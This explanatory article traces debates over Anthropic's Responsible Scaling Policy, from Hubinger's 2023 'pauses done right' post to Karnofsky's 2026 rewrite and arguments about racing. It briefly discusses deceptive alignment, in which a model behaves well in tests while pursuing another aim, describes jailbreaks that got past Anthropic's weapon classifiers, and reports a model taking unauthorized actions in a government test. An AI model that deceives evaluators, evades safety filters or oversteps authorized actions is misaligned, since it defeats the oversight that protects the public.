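# How Anthropic employees have publicly defended the company's safety strategy

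## Why did Evan Hubinger call Anthropic's scaling policy a pause "done right"?

Anthropic is an American company that builds and sells large AI models under the name Claude. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Its leaders say that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. They also compete to have the most capable AI models in existence.

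People who fear such a catastrophe have always disagreed about this. Some went to work at Anthropic because they think that if somebody is going to build these systems, it should be a company whose staff take the danger seriously and can do safety research on the strongest models. Others think Anthropic is speeding up what it warns about. One critic in 2023 would not call it "responsible" to continue when Amodei himself had put the chance of a massive catastrophe or human extinction at 10–25%.

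Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the dangers of AI, and on the EA Forum, a similar site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic employees post on both, mostly in a personal capacity. Since 2023 they have answered, often at length and sometimes with irritation, critics who think the company should stop or that it has broken its word. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a defense that people still argue about, in a post on the scaling policy the company had published the month before.

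### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, which the company defined as harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model.

The policy is built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modeled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level specifies the safeguards Anthropic must have ready for models with a given degree of dangerous capability. To train and keep such a model, the company needs containment measures, which are mostly meant to prevent theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It also needs deployment measures before anyone inside or outside the company may use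 the model.

| Level | What the model can do | Needed to train and keep it | Needed to put it to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic (a chess program, say) | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2 in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to matter | Security against opportunistic attackers; regular tests for signs of ASL-3 | Ordinary good practice, such as usage rules and refusal training |
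| ASL-3 | Substantially more help with catastrophic misuse than search engines or textbooks give, or early signs of being able to replicate on its own | Security that would probably stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states | Attacks by expert testers that fail to extract catastrophic help; automated misuse detection |
| ASL-4 | Left open, with a promise to define it before training ASL-3 models | Left open | Left open |

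To find out when a model was nearing the next level, Anthropic committed to testing it every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It aimed to set the warning threshold about sixfold below the level that worried it, so that a model that crossed the threshold just after one test would be tested again before it reached the dangerous level. For autonomous replication, the draft tests were tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks.

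If the test indicated danger and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic could continue training once it had activated them. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. In bold type, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

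Anthropic had two ways out of the policy's restrictions. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. And in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions in consultation with governments. Under a footnote, Anthropic could not treat a dangerous model as acceptable merely because other companies had dangerous models too.

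### Hubinger's case

Hubinger (2023) began *RSPs are pauses done right* by declaring a conflict of interest. He worked at Anthropic on "model organisms of misalignment", models that researchers deliberately give bad tendencies in order to study them, and he had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP). He had also spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders are among the people most pessimistic about AI and least inclined to trust a policy like the RSP.

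Hubinger was writing after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause of at least six months on training any AI system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He welcomed the pressure, but he thought that "pause", unlike a responsible scaling policy (RSP), gave companies and legislators nothing definite to enact.

Hubinger's case depends on the difference between capability evaluations and safety evaluations. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copy itself onto other machines and keep running. A safety evaluation tests whether it would try. Hubinger held that careful engineers could already run capability evaluations reliably, because they could fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on the dangerous task and see how far it got. Nobody knew how to run a reliable safety evaluation,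 because a model might behave well in every test only because it had learned that good behavior served some other aim, which researchers call deceptive alignment. He expected that developers would need "understanding-based" evaluations to rule this out, which check whether they understand the model's inner workings well enough to do so.

From there he laid out how things might go well:

1. AI companies publish RSPs and promise to stop scaling at certain capability levels until they meet certain safety targets. At first capability evaluations do almost all the work, by showing that the models are too weak to take over anything. For higher levels the companies admit in writing that they do not know what would demonstrate safety.
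2. Governments use the system that they find in place as the basis for hard regulation.
3. Researchers work out understanding-based evaluations before anyone needs them.
4. Governments make those evaluations a hard gate for every model that might be capable of a takeover.
5. Companies that reach the gate either pass it, by solving mechanistic interpretability (reading a network's computations from the inside), or stay stuck, and then shift resources from scaling to interpretability until they can.

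Hubinger called this one possible story of success and said he did not expect it to happen by default. That caution matters because no company can make governments act or guarantee that research will succeed on schedule.

Most of Hubinger's reasons for liking the plan were political. Companies and governments give up future value more readily than present value, so they will accept strict conditions on models that do not exist yet. He also argued that early wins lead to later ones, citing research that US presidents gain influence with Congress by passing laws rather than using it up. Once most of an industry has accepted a standard, legislators know what to do about the few firms that have not. And since the conditions apply only to dangerous models, people who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous have little reason to object.

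Hubinger defended the claim in his title by arguing that anyone who wants a pause, rather than a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it. "In that case, just advocate for that condition being baked into RSPs!" he wrote. He thought even those who wanted a full stop would do best to ask for an RSP with thresholds that no one could meet. In the comments he stated his own position more bluntly: "I am in favor of pausing/stopping AI development".

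An RSP is only partly equivalent to a pause. Both are conditional, but the letter's signatories wanted scaling to stop until somebody showed that it was safe, whereas an RSP lets scaling continue until a test shows that it is unsafe. Hubinger's political argument is a reason to accept that difference, but a reader who thinks the next model might already be the dangerous one has little cause to do so. He conceded as much when a commenter pressed him. He replied that he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial extinction risk, and that if it did, "we've mostly already lost", since no existing regulation could deal with it.

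### Objections to the post

Hubinger answered many of the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*. One commenter called the post the clearest account so far of how RSPs could help, but said it would give policymakers far too optimistic a picture. The commenter argued that a good RSP would commit a company to specific tests for specific dangers and to specific consequences, and that the existing one came closer to a request for trust. Hubinger replied that he was deliberately describing success, because people need a clear account of it to work toward it, and that he was glad to see others push for stronger measures. Another commenter feared policies that would look adequate to a government but wouldn't be. "I definitely share this worry," Hubinger wrote, and gave it as a reason for the public to scrutinize RSPs.

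Supporters outside Anthropic judged the political risk differently. One wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that people with more policy experience broadly expected RSPs to help efforts at regulation. He said he had mostly recommended RSPs where the likely alternative was to do less. In 2023, both sides had little evidence beyond their own sense of how legislators think.

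The doubts about testing were more technical. Hubinger had written that an RSP takes effect when models have dangerous capabilities. A commenter corrected him, saying that it takes effect only when someone has recognized a capability as dangerous and detected it in a model, and that either step can fail. Hubinger responded that capability evaluation was "mostly a solved problem in theory". The reply was that this was too strong, because certifying a model as harmless would require testers to draw out its abilities as well as anyone ever will, including with tools that do not exist yet. Hubinger had also argued that dangerous capabilities rise together, so it hardly matters which one is measured. Someone else replied that once companies have to pass a given test, they will work on suppressing whatever it measures, which will weaken the correlation.

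A commenter who knew neuroscience raised a broader version of the worry. The commenter said that neuroscientists measure reaction times and brain waves and call the result a theory of attention, but admit in private that they have no idea what attention is. AI researchers would do the same, the commenter argued, if people demanded concrete safety metrics too early. Hubinger replied that his proposal explicitly left a gap where understanding was missing, and that every success story in AI safety assumes a solution to some unsolved problem.

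One critic suggested that the policy could at least require a future test of understanding, which would be valid only if, say, two out of three named outside researchers approved it. Hubinger worried that any such test set up in 2023 would be too easy to game. His caution about premature metrics is reasonable, but he did not really address the critic's proposal to have outside researchers judge the test later.

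Outside the thread, *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, whose title reverses Hubinger's, compared RSPs with nuclear power regulation. The US nuclear regulator requires that a reactor design's estimated rate of core damage be no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's RSP had levels and safeguards but gave no tolerable probability of disaster to check them against.

Other readers objected to the wording. One complained that "done right" suggests the pause works, when the best option available might still fail. Hubinger said he meant that RSPs were "the most effective way to implement a pause that I know of" and that he could not see what else the title would mean. Joe Collman, a frequent critic of RSPs on the forum, disliked "responsible scaling" for a similar reason. He pointed out that a responsible fishing policy implies that the fishing will continue. A defender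 of the open letter added that a company that pauses until it feels safe is under the same competitive pressure during the pause as before it, which is a reason to let someone else make the decision.

### "Very clear" conditions

The sharpest exchange came two weeks later under another post, Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023). Karnofsky, who was then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote that he would prefer a global pause but saw RSPs as a good compromise. A commenter called Akash objected that Anthropic's RSP did not make clear when the company "would actually pause", for how long, or what would let it resume.

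Hubinger took this badly and answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that Akash could not have read the document. He quoted the bold sentence about pausing, the security and red-teaming requirements for ASL-3, and the definition of an ASL-3 model, and finished by deploring "exceedingly lazy takes". In the same comment he said that he considered the current conditions and safeguards insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe. He objected only to Akash's denial that the document contained them.

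Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sided with Akash. He granted that the deployment measures were real but said they have no bearing on when a company stops training bigger models. The remaining measures, on security, were things Anthropic could do whenever it liked, however its models turned out to behave. They would cost money, but Habryka could not picture a situation in which Anthropic wanted to keep scaling and couldn't, which is what he took "pause" to mean. He added that OpenAI had promised a good part of its computing power to alignment research, and nobody would call that a commitment to pause conditionally.

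Hubinger accepted that the RSP did not yet spell out conditions for halting training other than security ones. He agreed that Anthropic could always meet the existing conditions with enough time and effort, and that this made the RSP "relatively weak" as a pause commitment. But he maintained that the safeguards had to come before the model, so training would have to wait if they were not ready. He also thought that merely possessing a model just over the ASL-3 line posed little risk, so it made sense to focus mainly on security and deployment. He agreed that a great deal now depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4. He concluded that the company had still committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances, a claim Habryka called "only barely denotatively true but not connotatively".

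Hubinger was right about the policy's wording. The procedure for a tripped alarm includes an instruction to stop training and a condition for starting again, so Akash's charge, as he phrased it, was mistaken. Hubinger was also right to disagree with a third commenter, who read "and/or" in the bold sentence as permission to delay a release while training continued. Containment and deployment have separate triggers in the policy, and the containment trigger does stop training. But Akash had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and Habryka answered that question better, because a requirement that a rich company can meet by spending money delays the company only if it plans badly.

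The two men agreed to use a forecast to settle the matter. Habryka opened a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, titled *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause…*. It resolves Yes if those commitments caused Anthropic to delay scaling for at least a month. Habryka and Hubinger judge the outcome together, with five other researchers available if they disagree. At Hubinger's request, it can resolve No only once Anthropic reaches ASL-4 or both judges think the answer will no longer change.

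Early in the debate, a participant cited the market's price as 35%. It had fallen to 21% by February 2025, and in October 2025 the market was still unresolved at 11%. Between those two dates, Anthropic reached the level in question. A trader on another Manifold question, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, pointed out that the company activated its ASL-3 standards when it launched Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. Anthropic announced no halt in training before then, though Hubinger had warned in 2023 that it might not make a pause public.

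In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as its most significant update yet. The market's creator had said early on that a rewrite that was not strictly stronger would mean No, because it would show that the original commitments had not mattered. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that year, after incidents that included unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some of its own training the month before for a similar reason. Anthropic's pause is evidence against the view that a frontier company would never stop for safety. It does little to support a Yes, because Anthropic paused over a model's actions and not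 because it lacked a safeguard on the 2023 list. Habryka had complained that the conditions on that list had nothing to do with how models behave.

### The title in retrospect

At the start of 2025, during LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2023, one reviewer found Hubinger's post mostly reasonable but faulted it for not saying that voluntary commitments were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a decent level of safety. The reviewer thought "Voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, but that the same claim about RSPs imposed through regulation, perhaps international regulation, "could be roughly right". The reviewer still considered voluntary RSPs useful, provided that a company was open about when it would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

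The reviewer also thought that events had made the plan look worse. Hubinger had counted on most companies adopting good policies and on governments then dealing with the rest. Some of that had happened. In a later comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long term benefit*, one reader judged Anthropic's original policy a likely catalyst for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, though he also thought that Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly. But the reviewer saw no path to reasonable policies at 80% of companies if powerful AI came soon. After well over a year, Anthropic had not yet written its own ASL-4 requirements. Durable regulation of American companies also seemed unlikely. The EU's AI Act came closest, but the reviewer doubted that it would last.

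Hubinger answered that he had emphasized regulation "about as strongly as is possible", since government action was the second step of his plan. The reviewer agreed that he had emphasized it, but wished he had said explicitly that voluntary RSPs would probably not be enough and would not be pauses done right.

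## Why did Holden Karnofsky argue first for if-then commitments and then for dropping the promise to pause?

Holden Karnofsky helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023, and he led the 2026 rewrite that removed the general promise to pause from Anthropic's policy. He has defended both decisions in detail, so readers can compare what he wrote before joining the company with what he wrote afterwards.

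Karnofsky had close ties to Anthropic throughout. In *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) adds that he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it. He joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main focus.

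### The case for if-then commitments

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop and pitch if-then commitments. He gave his reasons in *We're Not Ready*. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and on the current path, so he preferred a global pause. But he knew that few people shared his estimates, and he feared a partial pause in which only the cautious developers stopped. He thought people who considered the dangers remote might still agree to pause under stated conditions. He hoped that such a consensus would lead to regulation, which he thought should end up stricter than companies' own rules.

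He set out the scheme more fully in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the safeguards a developer must have ready for any model with that capability. Karnofsky's definition also includes a promise to delay deployment, development or both, if necessary, until the safeguards are ready.

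In Karnofsky's main example, the "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, who would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. A developer with such a model could offer it only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting that advice, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer who could not do this should not even keep the model. He said this would probably mean pausing development once warning signs appeared.

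Nobody can run the ideal test, which would have novices try to build a real weapon. Testers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. If a model does badly on those, it is probably not dangerous, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic later ran into this difficulty.

Karnofsky also saw that careful companies might keep such promises while careless ones rushed ahead, so he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if someone who wasn't complying was close to building more capable models. METR's suggested wording was more demanding, requiring the company first to exhaust other ways of reducing the danger and then to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

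On 10 December 2024, a few weeks before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky (2024) repeated the definition, including the delay, in another Carnegie paper. Six days later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued for releasing risk policies early and improving them through use. By February 2025 he was pressing Anthropic to rewrite its own risk policy.

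### What the rewrite took out and put in

Until the rewrite, Anthropic presented the RSP much as Hubinger had. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, the latest version, which took effect on 8 July 2026. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Hubinger had relied on that promise in 2023 when critics asked what would stop training after ASL-3. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders.

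Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further by separating what Anthropic plans to do from what it believes the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists are nearly the same for the least dangerous models but differ greatly for the most dangerous.

| What AI models can do | What Anthropic recommends for the industry | What Anthropic itself plans |
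|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the weights will become much more dangerous | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security one step below the top of a scale devised by RAND, a research institute | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
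| Automate the work of top research teams, above all in AI | The same argument for state-backed attackers and for insiders up to the chief executive, plus evidence that the models have no dangerous goals | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company grades itself on and may change. It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which it must assess how dangerous its models are and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

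Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public version. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to require a review, and the reviewers need its approval.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model at that threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case and it cannot match them. Both promises depend on knowledge of competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances.

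### Karnofsky's case from experience

Karnofsky took "significant responsibility" for the rewrite and said he was excited about nearly all of it. He says RSPs were supposed to push companies to do safety work, to try out measures that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

Karnofsky's best example of the old policy working is the defense against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic's researchers built classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Other staff had to run the classifiers cheaply in the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get partner companies to use them too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as robust to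 jailbreaks without something very like the RSP, but he is less sure the result was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Hubinger over the policy in 2023, doubted that it was much of a result, because he thought anyone serious could break any model's defenses in about ten hours. Another commenter pointed out that his example was a jailbreak involving a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had explicitly left out of its ASL-3 announcement. One of the people behind the jailbreak conceded the point, but added that they had later got past the biological filters too, in perhaps 40 person-hours, and had reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. Karnofsky's label, "partial success", looks about right. The filters make misuse take more work, but 40 hours is not much to a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

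Karnofsky reports a mixed record on security. The RSP led to a company-wide effort to protect model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. He thinks this was a decent bet, but worries that it drew attention away from duller work that would have made the company safer against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required stopping a sophisticated employee from stealing a model. Karnofsky thought that goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier standard, which didn't require this, even without the data limits.

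The main problem was ASL-4, which Anthropic had never fully defined but which people generally took to require protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except to pause, potentially for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone. That left staff to try long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline slipped, and the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared.

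He also felt that the policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. A finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a ruinous pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but the evidence seldom settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said it weakened the company's case when asking others to act.

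Karnofsky concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compared it to running a 5K, where he would go faster trying for a personal record than for a world record. He also thinks the old policy got most of its force from embarrassment. Everyone at Anthropic knew leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. A Roadmap goal can work the same way without the threat of a pause.

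There is a little early evidence on this. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had expressed only moderate confidence at the start, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal concerned jailbreaks, where the old policy had also worked. Testing Karnofsky's theory requires results in areas such as security, where the old targets had failed.

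### Objections to the rewrite

Several readers said Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter granted that everybody expected the policy to change, but thought people had expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the removal of the if-then structure. The commenter wrote that many had relied on the promise, even in choosing careers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also wrote that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

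Karnofsky replied that his other projects had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have expected the same of RSPs. He guessed that there was some truth in the claims that people had relied on the commitments, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about "who promised what and who made important plans and decisions based on this". Someone answered that making safety commitments and then violating them is different from a project turning out differently from its first pitch. That distinction seems right. An inventor can reasonably expect a first version to fail, but people outside the company had no way to know which parts of the policy were provisional.

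Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Some had said it was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When he called such protection unachievable, they told him to defer to the company's security chief. He also described people who wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China and dismissed the risk that China would steal it, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that. These are one critic's recollections, and he names few of the people who made the assurances apart from Hubinger. Still, they describe one way the promise could have misled people who never read the policy.

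The commenter who raised the broken promise drew the opposite lesson from Karnofsky's account of pressure, arguing that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risk, that was a reason to doubt that it could govern itself. The commenter added that Anthropic had responded by committing itself to even less. Karnofsky answered that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He did not think such pressure showed that the company's governance had failed.

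Dropping the automatic pause only partly answers the objection. It gives staff one less reason to slant their findings, but a company that sells AI models will always have some reason to find them safe. The obvious alternative was to let outsiders judge whether the models are safe. Karnofsky favors outside review, but says that Anthropic has little experience with it and may struggle to find reviewers without ties to its staff. He admits that the threshold for requiring outside review should ideally be lower, and attributes the current one partly to the team running out of time.

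Others asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky said that this would not have been obviously wrong, but that it would have left staff with two incompatible plans. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could drop safety promises once those became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly before Anthropic needed the clause.

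Some readers took the rewrite as a decision to press on whatever the danger. Karnofsky replied that it only gave Anthropic flexibility, and that a unilateral pause might one day be right. The company has since used that flexibility. Besides halting training earlier in 2026, it postponed the general release of new advanced models in November so that safeguards could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay is six weeks and may be extended if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors, at least, did not treat a short delay as ruinous. But Karnofsky feared a pause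 that might last years, which nobody has tried.

### Was Karnofsky consistent?

Karnofsky says he was consistent, and his earlier writing supports him on the purpose of RSPs. In 2023 he wrote that they were not enough without regulation, and that he hoped somebody would make a first attempt at the problem and learn from its shortcomings. In the 2024 Carnegie paper he called the work "experimenting and prototyping", warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and proposed the escape clause. He did not list one company pausing alone among the benefits. Even Habryka, who accused other Anthropic staff of misleading him, said Karnofsky had been clear and consistent in their dealings.

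Karnofsky's position on what a policy should promise did change. In 2024 he argued that a company should delay by default, with an escape clause for exceptions, whereas version 3.0 requires delay only in exceptional cases. A passage in *We're Not Ready* is even harder to reconcile with his current view. He wrote there that if political support for strong regulation never came, it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses". By his own account that is roughly the world of 2026, yet he now thinks such promises do harm.

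His description of Anthropic's policy also changed. In the Carnegie paper, he wrote that the company "commits to pause AI deployment and development as needed", and he quoted the bold sentence in a note. In 2026 he wrote of "implied" unilateral commitments and of an impression that Anthropic was responsible for. Williams and Freund read the early versions as he had in the Carnegie paper. Anthropic does too, stating in version 3.4 that its previous policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The commitment was explicit, even though Anthropic kept the right to amend it.

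Karnofsky explains part of the change himself. He now thinks that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed. He had expected companies to object to targets they could not meet. He already doubted that anyone could protect models from state hackers if powerful AI came very soon, but he supported that target anyway because he thought it was good to agree on the goal and "figure something out" later. He did not foresee that people would treat the result as a hard promise, though he should have, given the wording he had helped to promote.

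One commenter was astonished that so few critics mentioned money, since Karnofsky stood to become very rich through his marriage if Anthropic went public. The conflict of interest is real, but he had disclosed a similar stake in 2023, when he was urging companies to promise conditional pauses, so it alone cannot explain why he changed his mind. His new job might explain it, either because he saw how the policy worked in practice or because he came to share the company's point of view. His account isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

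### Habryka and Hubinger again

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka quoted Hubinger's 2023 remarks about "very clear" pause conditions and "exceedingly lazy takes" as an example of how Anthropic employees had sold the RSP. Hubinger replied that the quotation was irrelevant because he had been answering a claim that the policy's conditions were unclear, and had shown that they were clear. Whether Anthropic might later change the policy was "not the claim I was responding to". He added that people should now put less faith in RSPs, because his argument for them had always depended on their turning into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

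Habryka answered that someone hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. He imagined telling a worried LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy clearly ruled out sharing private messages, then amending the policy a week later and sharing them. He pointed out that the original question was when Anthropic would *actually* pause. He also pasted the thread into Claude, and its response mostly supported his position.

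Hubinger is right about what the 2023 text contained and that his original post made government action an essential step, so he can consistently say that the plan has failed. He may even concede too much by saying so. Anthropic credits the principles behind RSPs with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require safety frameworks, and one commenter noted that under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. But governments have not built the hard gate that Hubinger described.

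But his defense leaves out that in 2023 he was answering people who doubted that Anthropic would stop. He told them that it had committed to stop under certain circumstances, but not that the commitment would lose its point if governments failed to act. Habryka is right that a promise gives little assurance if its maker can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep, since those were the cases Habryka's side cared about.

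Karnofsky goes too far in suggesting that such a promise does nothing. The old RSP got Anthropic to build defenses it would probably have neglected otherwise, and changing the policy took him a year of work he called "very long and effortful."

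## How do employees justify building frontier models during a race?

Anthropic will not promise to stop building frontier models unilaterally. Its employees mostly justify building them by arguing that other companies would do so anyway, and that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. Some early supporters thought they had backed a company that would study powerful models without trying to build the most powerful ones.

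### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

The disagreement became public on LessWrong in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, a model roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Others remembered the same attitude from around 2022, though one granted that it was never a hard public commitment. Defenders replied that Anthropic had said something closer to staying *on* the frontier, and that Claude 3 hardly beat GPT-4 on most tests and did worse than a newer version of GPT-4.

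Habryka asked whether Hubinger had checked with Anthropic's leaders if they had made different, possibly contradictory, commitments to different groups. Hubinger thought it was "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone" and was not particularly concerned. Habryka said he had talked to more people and would take "pretty strong bets" that this was not what had happened. He added that he had privately asked Hubinger to get better confirmation, and that Hubinger had not been interested at the time.

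Hubinger's explanation fits a rumor that reached people third-hand better than it fits the case of Moskovitz, who got his impression from the chief executive, although two people can misunderstand each other without an intermediary. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's staff might have known about the mistaken belief and let it stand because it helped the company. The commenter predicted that this would happen again with the RSP. Readers would expect a pause at ASL-3, Anthropic would say that its safeguards were good enough, and the company would have benefited from seeming more cautious than it was without having lied.

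Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, gives the most careful assessment by an employee in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He found at least some evidence that early investors had understood the company to be committed to staying behind the frontier. He thought that if Anthropic had made and broken such a commitment, people should trust its other safety commitments less. But he also believed that its reluctance to push the frontier had been real, because it had taken costly steps to avoid doing so. He thought that benefiting from a genuine reluctance that later gave way was different from breaking a promise. The distinction is fair to Anthropic's motives, but it does little for investors who relied on the reluctance lasting.

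Nobody now thinks Anthropic is hanging back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that it was "currently winning that AI race".

### What would a lone pause do?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gave the fullest argument against one company stopping alone, while explaining why the new policy no longer committed Anthropic to doing so. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see one company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", though he declined to name them. He also did not expect a pause to alarm governments into acting, because a company that stopped would probably seem to be crying wolf as long as the evidence of danger stayed as ambiguous as it had been at ASL-3.

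Amodei (2026) gives another reason to be in front in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices because recruits and customers want them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks a leader can influence other companies more in this way, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A leader also has more to offer in a truce, since its rivals gain more when it slows down.

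In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even today's best safety practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

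Karnofsky asks what happens if Anthropic stops while everyone else is racing. Other critics object to that starting point, saying that a credible commitment is supposed to prevent the race. Whether a commitment can do that depends on what rivals want and exactly what Anthropic commits to.

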